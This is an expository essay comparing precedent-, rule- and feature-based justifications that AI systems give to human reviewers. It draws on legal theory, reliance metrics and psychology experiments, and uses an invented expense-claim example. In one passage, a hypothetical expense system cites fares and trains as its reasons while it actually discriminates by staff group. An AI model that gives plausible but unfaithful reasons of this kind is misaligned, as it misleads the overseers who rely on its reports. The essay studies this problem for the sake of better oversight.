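# Do human overseers judge AI decisions better with precedents or with rules?

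## Precedents, rules and features as ways to justify a decision

Banks, hospitals, courts and online platforms use AI systems to make or propose decisions, often with a human overseer, or reviewer, who can accept, change or reject the result. Many systems justify each decision to the reviewer by citing similar past cases, stating a general rule, or showing which parts of the input counted most. These formats differ in what a reviewer can check, and a format that makes good decisions easier to accept may also make bad ones easier to accept. Lawyers have long compared deciding by precedent with deciding by rule, and psychologists and computer scientists have since run experiments on both.

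### A refused expense claim

An employee lands at 22:40, takes a taxi from the airport to her hotel and claims the 95-euro fare. Her company's AI system refuses the claim, and a reviewer in the finance department must decide whether to uphold the refusal.

Suppose first that the system cites two precedents. A precedent is a past case whose known outcome serves as a reason to decide a new case the same way. In March a colleague claimed 90 euros for a taxi from the same airport at 18:15, and the company refused. In May another colleague claimed 85 euros for the same ride at 01:30, and the company paid. This is a case-based justification, which many papers call an example-based explanation. The reviewer can look up both claims and confirm the outcomes. Comparing them with the new claim is harder, because the new ride resembles the March ride in that trains were still running and the May ride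 in that it was late. She might distinguish the March case, which means showing that it differs from the new one in a way that matters and so does not govern it. Legal theorists have formal accounts of when a precedent governs, but the two records don't contain one.

A rule-based justification would be that the company refuses a taxi claim if the fare is above 60 euros and a train was running on the same route. The reviewer can check the fare on the receipt, the train in the timetable, and the rule in the travel policy. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) describes a system that justifies legal decisions this way. The paper prefers enacted law to case law as the basis for justifications because enacted law binds every institution alike, while case law can differ between institutions and generally has no single authoritative wording.

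A feature-based justification might give the fare a weight of 0.5 towards refusal, the available train 0.3 towards refusal, and the late hour 0.1 towards payment. The reviewer can see whether the system had the right fare, and she can object if the features include one that should not count, such as the employee's department. She can't tell from the weights whether the system would have approved a fare of 70 euros.

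*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) shows the same contrast in its sample wording for a system that advises diabetes patients on insulin. Its rule advises a lower dose at temperatures below 10 degrees and a normal dose above 30. Its case-based version cites a lower dose that proved correct yesterday at 7 degrees and a normal dose that proved correct two months ago at 31. A patient given the rule knows what to expect at 9 degrees, though not between 10 and 30, while a patient given the cases has to guess where the advice changes.

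### What can go wrong, and what the reviewer is for

The refusal could rest on a wrong fact. For example, the system's timetable data might show a train that night when a strike had cancelled them all. The system could also have the facts right but misapply a good norm, for instance by counting a train to a suburb 12 kilometres short of the hotel as the same route. Or it could correctly apply a wrong norm. Suppose the company agreed last year to pay for a taxi whenever someone lands after 22:00, but nobody updated the system. The employee should then get her money even though the system has the right fare, a train was running and its rule covers the case.

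With the rule, the reviewer sees the words "a train was running on the same route", so she at least knows where to look for the strike and for the suburb. She also sees the outdated norm, which helps only if she knows about the agreement. The two precedents help her less in spotting the outdated norm, because a refusal at 18:15 and a payment at 01:30 fit the old rule and the new agreement equally well.

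In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) make a related distinction between inaccurate and unfair outputs, both of which an overseer has to detect. Rule-based systems can sometimes flag errors themselves. When the rules in *A decision-support system applied to Law* yield contradictory conclusions, the likely cause is a wrongly encoded rule or a missing exception, and the system records the conflict for an expert to resolve. The 22:00 agreement is also a missing exception, but the system would not flag it because it contradicts nothing in the rule base.

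Overseers may need to override a single wrong decision, predict what the system will do next, or notice that it follows the wrong norm. The finance department needs such predictions to choose which claims can go through without review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring and intervening to reduce risk. It separates real-time oversight, where someone corrects individual outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, where someone watches many outputs and has the system recalibrated, redesigned or retrained. It treats compliance officers as a further layer that enforces laws and contracts. Catching the strike is part of real-time oversight. Real-time oversight can also reveal the outdated norm, but fixing it takes someone who can change the system.

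European law explicitly covers the first job. The AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to interpret an output correctly, disregard, override or reverse it, and stay aware of a possible tendency to over-rely on it. They must also be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, which is close to the second job. The Act already applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

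### Misplaced trust

Overreliance means accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. On these definitions, trust is misplaced only when the advice is wrong. A reviewer who approves a correct refusal without reading it has been careless, but her trust did no harm on that claim. An experiment in which the AI is always right therefore can't measure misplaced trust, however much the participants like the explanations.

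This is arguably too harsh on the reviewer. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and she cannot spot the five errors, accepting everything seems sensible. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two standards. Outcome-graded reliance is judged by whether the advice turned out to be correct, and strategy-graded reliance by whether following it was reasonable given what the person could expect beforehand. The measures below are outcome-graded, which suits a comparison of justification formats because a good format should change what the reviewer can spot.

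Accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, is easier to collect but can hide whether reviewers catch the AI's errors. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example, worked out here for ten decisions, of which the AI gets seven right and three wrong. Without any explanation, people accept half of the advice at random and end up with five correct decisions. With explanation A, they accept only three pieces of advice, all correct, and override the other seven, including all three errors, which makes six correct decisions. With explanation B, they accept nine pieces of advice, including all three errors, and override one that was correct, which also makes six. Both explanations raise accuracy from 50 to 60 percent, although reviewers catch every error with A and none with B.

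The general point is that when an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people accept more of its advice tends to raise accuracy. For a person who can't tell good advice from bad, Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the expected accuracy as

accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

where A is the share of advice the person accepts and p is the AI's own accuracy. With p at 70 percent, going from accepting half the advice to accepting all of it lifts accuracy from 50 to 70 percent, and nobody has noticed a single mistake.

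### RAIR and RSR

To see whether advice changed someone's mind for better or worse, a researcher needs to know what the person would have decided alone. The usual design has three steps. The participant answers without help, then sees the AI's advice (with or without a justification), then answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on this design:

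RAIR (relative AI reliance) = cases where the person switched from a wrong first answer to correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

RSR (relative self-reliance) = cases where the person kept a correct first answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice

Take ten invented expense claims and one reviewer.

| Claim | Correct answer | First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened |
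|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pay | refuse | pay | pay | rightly switched |
| 2 | refuse | pay | refuse | refuse | rightly switched |
| 3 | refuse | pay | refuse | refuse | rightly switched |
| 4 | pay | refuse | pay | refuse | underreliance |
| 5 | pay | pay | refuse | pay | rightly held firm |
| 6 | pay | pay | refuse | refuse | overreliance |
| 7 | refuse | refuse | pay | pay | overreliance |
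| 8 | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | agreed, both right |
| 9 | pay | pay | pay | pay | agreed, both right |
| 10 | pay | refuse | refuse | refuse | agreed, both wrong |

Claims 1 to 4 have a wrong first answer and correct advice, and she switched on three of them, so RAIR is 3/4, or 0.75. Claims 5 to 7 have a correct first answer and wrong advice, and she kept her answer on one, so RSR is 1/3, or about 0.33. Her accuracy rose only from five out of ten to six, because she corrected three mistakes but made two new ones. A reviewer who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and one who never does scores the reverse. A reviewer needs to tell correct advice from wrong advice to score high on both.

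Both measures exclude claims 8 to 10. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree at the start because nobody can tell whether the final answer came from the advice or from the person. This matters most for claim 10, where the reviewer accepted wrong advice. That is overreliance in the broad sense, even though her own initial answer was also wrong. For a company that wants to know how many bad refusals go uncorrected, claim 10 matters as much as claims 6 and 7, but RSR alone would not include it.

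Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. About half saw only the AI's verdict, and the others also saw highlights of the words that had most influenced it. RAIR was 30 percent without highlights and 39 percent with them, while RSR was 72 and 69 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people did not simply defer to the AI more. That is plausible, but the rise in RAIR only just reached significance (p = 0.05), and the AI, normally right 86 percent of the time, was right on only half of the reviews the researchers had selected.

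The measures have since come into wider use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found RAIR in ten of them, RSR in nine and the answer-advice-answer design in 20. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) used both measures with 274 people to compare feature-based explanations, example-based explanations and a combination of the two. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people in the answer-advice-answer design may anchor on their first answer, and that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent first decision. The finance reviewer, for example, sees the refusal before she has formed any view of the claim. She may well defer more than someone who has already committed to an answer, so RSR figures from the laboratory could be too high.

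### Faithful and persuasive justifications

A justification is faithful if it reports what actually produced the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the justification. A justification can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the expense system is a neural network that learned from ten years of past decisions, and a separate program writes the rule about fares and trains afterwards. The program can produce a sensible rule for every refusal even if the network never used the timetable. Feature weights have a similar problem. As Casolin and colleagues explain, popular methods such as LIME and SHAP fit a simpler stand-in model to the original's inputs and outputs, and take the weights from that model.

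Reviewers can't detect this by reading the justification, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate it measures only plausibility. Better tests examine how the system behaves. One can run a rule on many claims and count how often it matches the network. For feature weights, one can delete the fare from the input and see whether the refusal changes. A pair of precedents can't be run like a rule, but one can show people a new input with the justification and ask them to predict the system's decision, which researchers call forward simulation. None of these tests is conclusive, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect faithfulness to come in degrees. The problem remains with language models, which can write fluent reasons for anything. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something researchers assess only through proxies,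 each with its own assumptions.

Fok and Weld think that a reviewer judging a single decision needs a way to verify the answer, and that it largely doesn't matter whether the justification is faithful to how the AI reached it. For example, if the AI claims that a maze has a path through it and draws the path, anyone can check by tracing the line, however the AI found it. They list 29 results from earlier studies. In five of these, the explanation clearly helped person and AI together do better than either alone, and in all five it allowed this kind of check. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, which leaves some room for fitting the theory to the data. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) also disputes the theory on formal grounds, because an explanation that verifies nothing can still be useful if it correlates with whether the AI is right.

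Jacovi and Goldberg had already imagined such a case, in which an AI system highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because highlighted punctuation would make them doubt the wrong answers, even though none of the highlights reflect how the system decides. Good performance by reviewers is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful either.

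It is much harder to do without for the other two jobs. Suppose the network refuses taxi claims from warehouse staff because it has learned from old decisions that they are rarely paid, but the rule-writing program gives the fare and the available train as the reasons for each refusal. A reviewer who checks the refusals one by one finds that the fare was above 60 euros and a train was running, so she upholds them all. But the network pays for the same ride when the sales team takes it, and she would only find that out by comparing the two sets of claims.

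## What legal theory says a reviewer can check

A reviewer can test a decision only against what its justification commits the decision-maker to. A company that explains a refusal with feature weights commits itself to almost nothing beyond that refusal. Citing a rule or a precedent would also commit it in other cases, though legal theorists disagree about how far.

### Rules and their purposes

A rule fixes the outcome whenever its conditions hold, so the company has to refuse everyone whose fare was above 60 euros when a train was running. The reviewer can check those conditions fairly easily, but it is harder to check whether the rule serves its purpose. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer pointed out that a rule generalises about what will usually serve a purpose, and so covers too much or too little. If the company wants to avoid paying for comfort when cheap transport would do,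 its rule covers too much when it blocks the claim of an employee with a broken leg, and too little when it allows a 55-euro taxi on a route that a train covers in ten minutes for 4 euros. Schauer thought that taking a rule seriously means applying it in some of these cases anyway, because an official who drops it whenever it fails its purpose is deciding by the purpose instead. So the reviewer may find that the rule fails its purpose and still have to uphold the refusal, unless she has the power to make exceptions.

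A standard, such as "the company pays reasonable travel costs", avoids these misfires by leaving the details to judgment. Louis Kaplow, a scholar of law and economics, distinguished rules from standards by when their content is worked out. The author of a rule does this before anyone acts, while whoever applies a standard does it afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, which favours rules for situations that come up often. A rule suits airport taxis, which come up every week, but an employee who hires a fishing boat because a storm has stopped the ferries probably needs a standard. Standards are less predictable, though. Someone at the taxi rank knows what a 60-euro limit means but can only guess what a stranger in finance will find reasonable. The reviewer has a similar problem if the AI system justifies a refusal by calling the fare unreasonable,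 because she can check that only against her own opinion.

Cass Sunstein, another legal scholar, warned that strict rules can lead people to use discretion secretly. A reviewer who feels sorry for the employee with the broken leg, but has no power to make an exception, might record that no train was running. The employee would get her money, but the next reviewer would have a precedent that misstates the facts.

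Even with a clear rule, borderline cases are hard to predict. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Caputo describes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that general words have a clear core and a vague fringe. In a rule that bans vehicles from a park, the word "vehicle" clearly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers a child's scooter. Similarly, "the same route" covers a train that stops outside the hotel, but someone has to decide whether it covers one that stops 12 kilometres short. Hart thought judges settle such questions one case at a time, so precedents gradually establish what the rule means.

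### Agreeing on a case without agreeing on why

A precedent commits the company to treating like cases alike, but it doesn't specify how they must be alike. In Sunstein's theory of analogical reasoning, as Caputo describes it, judges explain particular decisions by narrow, low-level principles and apply them to new cases, without needing to agree on anything deeper. Sunstein calls the results incompletely theorized agreements and values them because people with very different moral views can accept the same outcome.

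Three managers might have approved the May claim, the taxi at 01:30, for different reasons. One worried about safety at night, another thought it unfair to charge staff for a journey they couldn't avoid, and the third wanted to keep a good engineer. They could all sign the decision without discussing their reasons. That is a drawback for the reviewer, who can see from the record that the company paid but not which feature of the claim counted. The manager who worried about safety might well pay for a taxi at 22:40, while the one who thought the 01:30 taxi unavoidable would ask whether the employee could have taken the train.

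Ronald Dworkin, Sunstein's main opponent in Caputo's account, held that judges can't interpret cases without principles. His ideal judge first drafts several theories that might explain the precedents and rejects any that don't fit most of the important precedents. From the rest, she chooses the one that shows the law in its best moral light. "Pay when no train was running" and "pay when someone travels late at night" both fit the March and May claims, so Dworkin would have the reviewer ask which expresses the better principle.

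Sunstein objects that lawyers don't reason like this and that a diverse society could never agree on the principles. He also thinks that broad principles leave judges too free. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation. Justice Holmes compared sterilisation to compulsory vaccination, but on Sunstein's reading, Holmes started from a very general idea of public welfare and never tested it against narrower principles that would also explain the earlier cases. One such principle might be that a state may impose a minor injection to stop an epidemic, which explains compulsory vaccination just as well but doesn't support sterilisation.

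The example also shows how a precedent can make a terrible decision look sound. A reviewer who looked up the vaccination case would have found that Holmes had reported its outcome correctly. She would have caught the problem only by asking what made the two cases alike. Dworkin's method has the advantage of requiring her to ask that question, but two reviewers may still answer it differently. Dworkin conceded that each judge relies on a fairly individual set of rules of thumb.

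### Cases as sets of factors

Researchers in AI and law have tried to make "alike" precise. Since HYPO, a 1980s program that argued trade-secret disputes, many have represented a case as a set of factors, each favouring one side. The philosopher John Horty built a theory of precedent on this idea. According to the summary of his book, Horty (2025) wants to explain how earlier decisions constrain later courts while leaving them free to respond to new situations. *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning* (Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori, 2026) sets out his two models, the result model and the reason model.

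Adding one more precedent to the expense claim example shows both. Three years ago, a colleague carrying a heavy case of trade-fair equipment landed at 23:00 and took an 80-euro taxi, although a train was running. The company refused to pay for the taxi.

| Claim | Factors for refusal | Factors for payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | high fare, train running | none | refused |
| May | high fare | late hour | paid |
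| Equipment | high fare, train running | late hour, heavy load | refused |
| New claim | high fare, train running | late hour | open |

In the result model, a precedent forces its outcome on a new case if every difference between them leaves the new case at least as strong for that outcome, as *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains. Let P and C be the factors for and against the outcome in the precedent, and P′ and C′ those in the new case. With ⊆ meaning "is contained in", the precedent forces its outcome when

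P ⊆ P′ and C′ ⊆ C

The equipment claim passes both tests. The new claim has the same two factors for refusal, and its only factor for payment, the late hour, was also present in the equipment claim. If the company refused someone who had a late flight and a heavy load, it can't consistently pay someone who had only a late flight.

The March claim fails the second test because it lacked a factor that favors payment here, the late hour, so the reviewer can distinguish it. She can also distinguish the May claim, since no train was running at 01:30. If March and May are the only precedents, the company can refuse or pay without contradicting itself, so a system that cites March has shown only that the company may refuse, not that it must.

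The reason model also takes account of why the earlier decision-maker chose the outcome. The stated reason may include only some of the factors on the winning side, and the decision ranks that reason above all the opposing factors together. If the company refused the equipment claim because a train was running, it established that

train running > late hour + heavy load

Paying the new claim because of the late hour would rank the late hour above the train. That would contradict the earlier ranking, so the company must refuse. No factor favored payment in the March refusal, so that decision did not rank the train above anything, and the reviewer can distinguish it as before.

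The two models lead to different conclusions if the new fare is 55 euros. The new claim then lacks the high fare, so the equipment claim no longer forces a refusal in the result model. It still does in the reason model, because the company gave the train as its only reason. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as a special case of the reason model, in which the reason contains every factor on the winning side.

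Under the reason model, the reviewer can also check the reason the system gives, because the same refusal can be consistent with the precedents for one reason and inconsistent for another. Suppose the company paid the May claim because of the late hour, and so ranked the late hour above a high fare. With only March and May on file, the system can refuse the new claim because a train was running, but not because of the fare alone, since that would reverse the May ranking.

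All of this depends on someone having chosen the factors. The table treats 22:40 and 01:30 as equally late, and it counts a train as running, even one that stops in a suburb. *Rule-based Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2026) addresses part of this problem by splitting a decision into steps. Basic facts, such as where the train stops, support an intermediate conclusion, such as that a train was available, and that conclusion then counts towards the outcome. Each step has its own reason, so a past decision can constrain one step without settling the whole claim. If the company once decided that a train stopping 8 kilometres short was no real alternative, the reviewer can use that decision against a refusal that relies on a train stopping 12 kilometres short.

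### When precedents conflict

The company agreed to pay for taxis after 22:00. Last November, after that agreement, it paid for an 80-euro taxi taken by a colleague who had landed at 22:15, although a train was running. This claim has exactly the same factors as the new one, so it requires payment, while the equipment claim requires refusal. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* calls such a collection of cases inconsistent and gives a similar example, in which one precedent requires a decision for the plaintiff and another requires a decision for the defendant.

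*Hardness of Case-Based Decisions* (Zheng, Grossi and Verheij, 2021) uses conflicts like this to define how hard a case is. A case is easy when all the relevant precedents agree. It is harder when they disagree, though a landmark decision that overturned the old doctrine, or a decision by a higher court, can sometimes settle it. When no precedent matches, past decisions don't determine the outcome. The finance department could settle its conflict by date, because the equipment claim comes from before the agreement. Rotolo and colleagues also rank precedents, for instance by the level of the court, and their method leaves a case undecided if the most similar precedents conflict and none has priority. An AI system built on that method could then pass the claim to a person.

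A reviewer who sees only the equipment claim would not know there was a conflict. She could confirm the record, compare the factors, find that the precedent forces a refusal, and uphold a wrong decision. To catch the error, she would have to search the company's files for a better opposing case. A rule-based justification can also leave out an exception, but she can read a travel policy in an afternoon, while there may be tens of thousands of past claims to search.

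HYPO's way of arguing suggests a remedy. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) describes three steps: one side cites a precedent, the other side distinguishes it or cites a counterexample, and the first side replies. For the original pair of claims, the system would cite the March claim for refusal. It would then point out the late hour and cite the May claim for payment, and finally reply that no train was running in May. The reviewer would start with the best case on each side and the difference that matters between them, though she would still have to trust the search that found the cases.

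### Does every precedent hide a rule?

Anyone who uses the March claim as a precedent has to decide that the fare and the train matter and the colour of the taxi doesn't. Critics of analogical reasoning conclude that a rule about relevance is what actually determines the outcome. In Hart's example, which Caputo retells, a father takes off his hat in church to show his son how to behave, but the boy can't tell from the act alone whether he should also use his left hand. If the critics are right, a system that cites cases has left out the rule it relied on, and the reviewer would be better off reading that rule.

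Sunstein accepts much of this, including that everything resembles everything else in countless ways and that an analogy can't supply the criteria it needs. But he argues that general theories are too inflexible to do better, and that firm judgments about particular cases deserve priority over principles. In his view, people test a principle against such judgments and revise it when it conflicts with them. In later work he conceded that choosing between analogies requires some theory, though he still regards analogy as central to legal reasoning.

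Horty gives a more exact reply in his paper *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, which argues that courts are best understood as gradually building a shared ranking of reasons, instead of making and modifying rules. A rule that refuses every claim when a train was running would refuse the employee with the broken leg. On Horty's account, the decision on the equipment claim ranks the train above a late hour and a heavy load, but no one has yet ranked it against an injury, so the company remains free to pay her.

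But the same paper proves that two models of precedent that look different are equivalent, one built on ranked reasons and the other on rules that later courts may modify within limits. A critic can therefore translate the ranking back into a rule to refuse a claim when a train was running, unless the claim has some factor favoring payment other than a late hour or a heavy load. I think the critics are right about relevance, since someone must choose the factors before comparing cases. They are less convincing about weight, because the translated rule has an open-ended exception for every factor that no past case included, and the company learns which factors belong in it only by deciding more cases.

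A case-based justification therefore has to include the factors that make the two cases alike, not just their records. The reviewer can then object that one of the factors shouldn't count or that another is missing.

### Caputo's argument for combining rules and cases

Caputo thinks that people who train AI systems face the same choice as legal theorists, between Dworkin's theory and Sunstein's, and should not pick one over the other. He compares Dworkin's theory to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on feedback that another model gives based on written principles. He compares Sunstein's to a University of Washington proposal to guide models with a collection of decided cases.

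The public can read and debate principles, but they can be very vague. Caputo cites an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model on little more than the principle that it should do what is good for humanity. This model detected harmful content better than one trained on human ratings. However, the researchers warned that this approach leaves it to the AI to interpret "good for humanity", and they found that more specific principles gave them better control over particular behaviours.

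The Washington team took legal questions from an internet forum and asked legal experts which details would change their view of an AI's answer. The experts named details such as the user's location and whether vulnerable people were involved. A language model then changed those details to produce variants of each case, and members of the public judged how an AI should respond to them. Decided variants can show exactly where an answer should change, for instance when the user is a minor. But the objection about relevance still applies, because the variants only cover details that the experts thought of, and Caputo sees no way to predict fully how a model will extend the cases to new ones.

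He proposes using each format to make up for what the other lacks. People would first choose principles, and a language model would generate borderline cases for them to decide. Their decisions would clarify what the principles mean in practice, and the principles would show which similarities between cases matter. When people who favour different principles reach the same verdict, they would have what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. When two principles conflict, the verdicts would show which one people prioritize.

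The argument is plausible, but Caputo offers no experiment of his own and says that the combinations need testing. When he wrote, nobody had trained a language model on the Washington team's cases, though the approach had led to tests of precedents as a guide for human and AI decisions. He also discloses that he began working with the team after drafting the article.

Caputo writes about training AI systems, but a justification could combine rules and precedents in the same way. The expense system could state its rule about fares and trains and cite a past decision that a train stopping 10 kilometres from the hotel counted as the same route. The reviewer would then know how the company had interpreted the rule's vague words, and could dispute that interpretation. The past decision would be much weaker support if the system had made it by applying the same rule without human review. A system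 that applies an outdated rule this way keeps producing precedents that agree with it, and a reviewer who sees the rule and three matching cases may mistake them for four separate reasons to refuse.

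## Psychology experiments on judging by rule and by similarity

People judging a new case may simply recall a similar one and expect the same outcome, without looking for a rule behind it. Psychologists have studied this for decades, mostly by having people judge invented animals, patients or shapes.

### Two ways to set a dose

*Neural substrates of similarity and rule-based strategies in judgment* (von Helversen, Karlsson and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a doctor choosing a dose. In rule-based judgment, she applies a general relation between the patient's symptoms (the cues) and the dose, such as giving a high dose whenever symptoms are severe and the patient is in no risk group. In similarity-based judgment, she recalls similar patients and the doses they needed. Psychologists call these remembered cases exemplars. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) locates the difference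 in how the mind matches stored information to a new item. A rule's condition either holds or doesn't, while a remembered patient can resemble the new one more or less closely.

Judging by rule is more accurate in some cases, and judging by similarity is more accurate in others. One invented patient in the experiment by von Helversen and colleagues needed a dose of 213 milligrams. A rule that counted the symptoms calling for a higher dose gave 209, but the most similar known patient, who differed in one symptom, had needed 227. For another patient, who needed 205, the rule again gave 209, while judging by similarity gave 204.

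People often seem to mix the two. Bröder, Gräf and Kieslich (2017), in *Measuring the relative contributions of rule-based and exemplar-based processes in judgment*, built a model called RulEx-J to estimate the mixture:

J = α × JR + (1 − α) × JE

Here J is the person's judgment, JR is the estimate from the rule, JE is the estimate from remembered exemplars, and α is the weight on the rule, between 0 and 1.

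In the main task, students rated how ill fictitious patients were on a scale from 0 to 100. Each patient had four symptoms, each in a milder or a worse form. For all but two of the 16 patients, severity was 10 points, plus 25 for the worse form of the first symptom, 20 for the second, 15 for the third and 13 for the fourth. By this rule, a new patient with the worse form of all four scores 83. Suppose a student knows the rule but also remembers three earlier patients, and that the similarity between two patients halves with each symptom on which they differ.

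| Remembered patient | Worse form of | Severity | Similarity to the new patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | symptoms 1, 2 and 4 | 68 | 0.5 |
| B | symptoms 1 and 2 | 55 | 0.25 |
| C | symptoms 2 and 4 | 43 | 0.25 |

The exemplar estimate is the average severity weighted by similarity. The similarities happen to add up to 1, so there is no need to divide by their sum:

JE = 0.5 × 68 + 0.25 × 55 + 0.25 × 43 = 58.5

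This estimate could never exceed 68, the highest severity the student remembers, because an average stays within the range of the numbers averaged. The rule has no such limit, so researchers use extreme new cases to tell the two processes apart.

Bröder and colleagues ran one version of the task with 60 students, some of whom saw a photo of a man next to each patient's symptoms. The average α was 0.79 without photos and 0.59 with them. In the example, these weights give judgments of about 78 and 73, so the photo would move the student's judgment five points further from the correct answer. The researchers had expected such a shift because a face makes a patient easier to remember as an individual. When students had to pick the sicker of two patients, those who had seen photos did better if at least one patient was familiar, but worse if both were new.

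The estimates of α deserve some caution. In an earlier experiment, Bröder and colleagues told some students to find the rule and others to memorise the cases. When the cases were patients, α was 0.87 for students told to find the rule and 0.67 for those told to memorise, as one would hope. When the cases were poisonous bugs with the same underlying numbers, α was 0.76 for both groups, and the researchers could not explain why.

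### Builders and Diggers

Bröder's students had to work out the rule themselves, whereas a reviewer who gets a rule-based justification can read the rule. The classic experiment on people who know the rule from the start is Allen and Brooks's *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule* (1991).

In *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule* (Thibaut and Gelaes, 2006), participants sorted drawings of imaginary animals into Builders and Diggers. An animal was a Builder if it had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Participants practised on eight animals and then sorted eight new ones, each of which matched an old animal in everything except the spots. For half of the new animals, adding or removing spots changed the category, so a new Digger could look almost exactly like an old Builder. People were slower or less accurate on these misleading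 lookalikes than on the other new animals, even though the rule sorted all of them correctly.

That would suggest that a misleading precedent can sway a reviewer even when the rule is clear. But the rule in the experiment may have encouraged people to judge by similarity. Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos (2002), in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application*, point out that "at least two of three features" amounts to asking how close an animal comes to a perfect Builder. Brumby and Hahn (2007), in *Rules and Exemplars in Categorization*, note that similarity was correlated with whether the rule applied, so it made sense for participants to pay attention to it. Some participants may also have fallen back on similarity because the rule was fairly complicated and they found it hard to use.

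Thibaut and Gelaes found two more problems. First, for someone who checks the legs, then the body, then the spots, the misleading animals always took three checks and the harmless ones only two. If the legs and body agree, they settle the category, and changing the spots makes no difference. If they disagree, the spots decide, and changing them produces a misleading lookalike. Second, the harmless group included all the animals whose three features pointed to the same category, which are the easiest to sort. When Thibaut and Gelaes controlled for both problems, 24 students showed no effect of misleading likeness. The effect returned in their second experiment, where the new animals looked even more like the old ones. So a misleading lookalike can probably interfere with a known rule, but it may have to be very close.

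### Likeness that has nothing to do with the rule

Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues (2010) tested this more strictly in *Exemplar similarity and rule application*, which reports four experiments where similarity depended only on features that weren't part of the rule. The rule was always right. It had three features in Experiments 1, 3 and 4, and only one in Experiment 2.

In Experiments 1 and 3, an object belonged to the category if it had upside-down triangles at the sides, a cross in the middle and a curly line on top. Participants learned this rule, looked at 12 objects that satisfied it, three times each, and then judged 96 new objects. Half of these satisfied the rule and half broke it. In each half, some objects looked familiar because they shared irrelevant parts, such as a round body, with the 12 examples. Equally many had irrelevant parts in shapes that no example had. Anyone who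 judged only by similarity to the examples would have been right half of the time. The main difference was that in Experiment 3 participants saw on the screen after each answer whether they were right.

Brumby and Hahn and the 2002 report give the results, from which the percentages for each type of object follow.

| | Experiment 1, no feedback | Experiment 3, feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 42 | 40 |
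| Errors on all objects | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Errors, satisfies rule, looks familiar | 46 (4.6%) | 21 (2.2%) |
| Errors, satisfies rule, looks unfamiliar | 61 (6.1%) | 36 (3.8%) |
| Errors, breaks rule, looks familiar | 92 (9.1%) | 70 (7.3%) |
| Errors, breaks rule, looks unfamiliar | 107 (10.6%) | 60 (6.3%) |
| Response time, satisfies rule, looks familiar | 1,005 ms | 1,290 ms |
| Response time, satisfies rule, looks unfamiliar | 1,070 ms | 1,405 ms |

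People were faster and more accurate when an object that satisfied the rule also looked like the examples. The differences were statistically significant but small. In both experiments, an unfamiliar look led to 15 extra errors in about a thousand answers and slowed people by roughly a tenth of a second. This delay did not shrink reliably with practice.

People sometimes failed to see that the rule covered an unfamiliar object. For oversight, it would be more worrying if resemblance to the examples had led them to accept objects that broke the rule, but neither experiment found this. The small differences for rule-breaking objects go in opposite directions, and neither is significant. In Experiment 1, people rejected familiar-looking rule-breakers faster than unfamiliar ones. If the resemblance had made them inclined to answer yes, they should have been slower. Perhaps familiar shapes are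 just quicker to take in.

Hahn and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the effects of similarity are mandatory and beyond conscious control, which may be a little strong. In the 2002 report, 45 people used a one-feature rule, made errors on fewer than 3 percent of objects and showed no consistent effect of similarity. However, Bröder and colleagues report that all four of the 2010 experiments, including the one with a one-feature rule, found an effect on errors, response times or both. The effect seems to be common, but its size may well depend on how hard the rule is to apply.

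### Why feedback did not remove the effect

One possible explanation is that people usually apply the rule but now and then take a shortcut and go by likeness. Brumby and Hahn (2017), in *Ignore Similarity If You Can*, tested this with a computer model adapted from earlier work by Anderson and Betz. For each object, the model could take one of two routes. On the rule route, it recalled the rule and checked the three features. On the exemplar route, it answered yes if one of the 12 examples came to mind, and no otherwise. It chose the route with the higher expected utility, which apart from some random noise was

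U = P × G − C

where P is the estimated chance that the route gives the right answer, G is the value of a right answer and C is the time the route takes.

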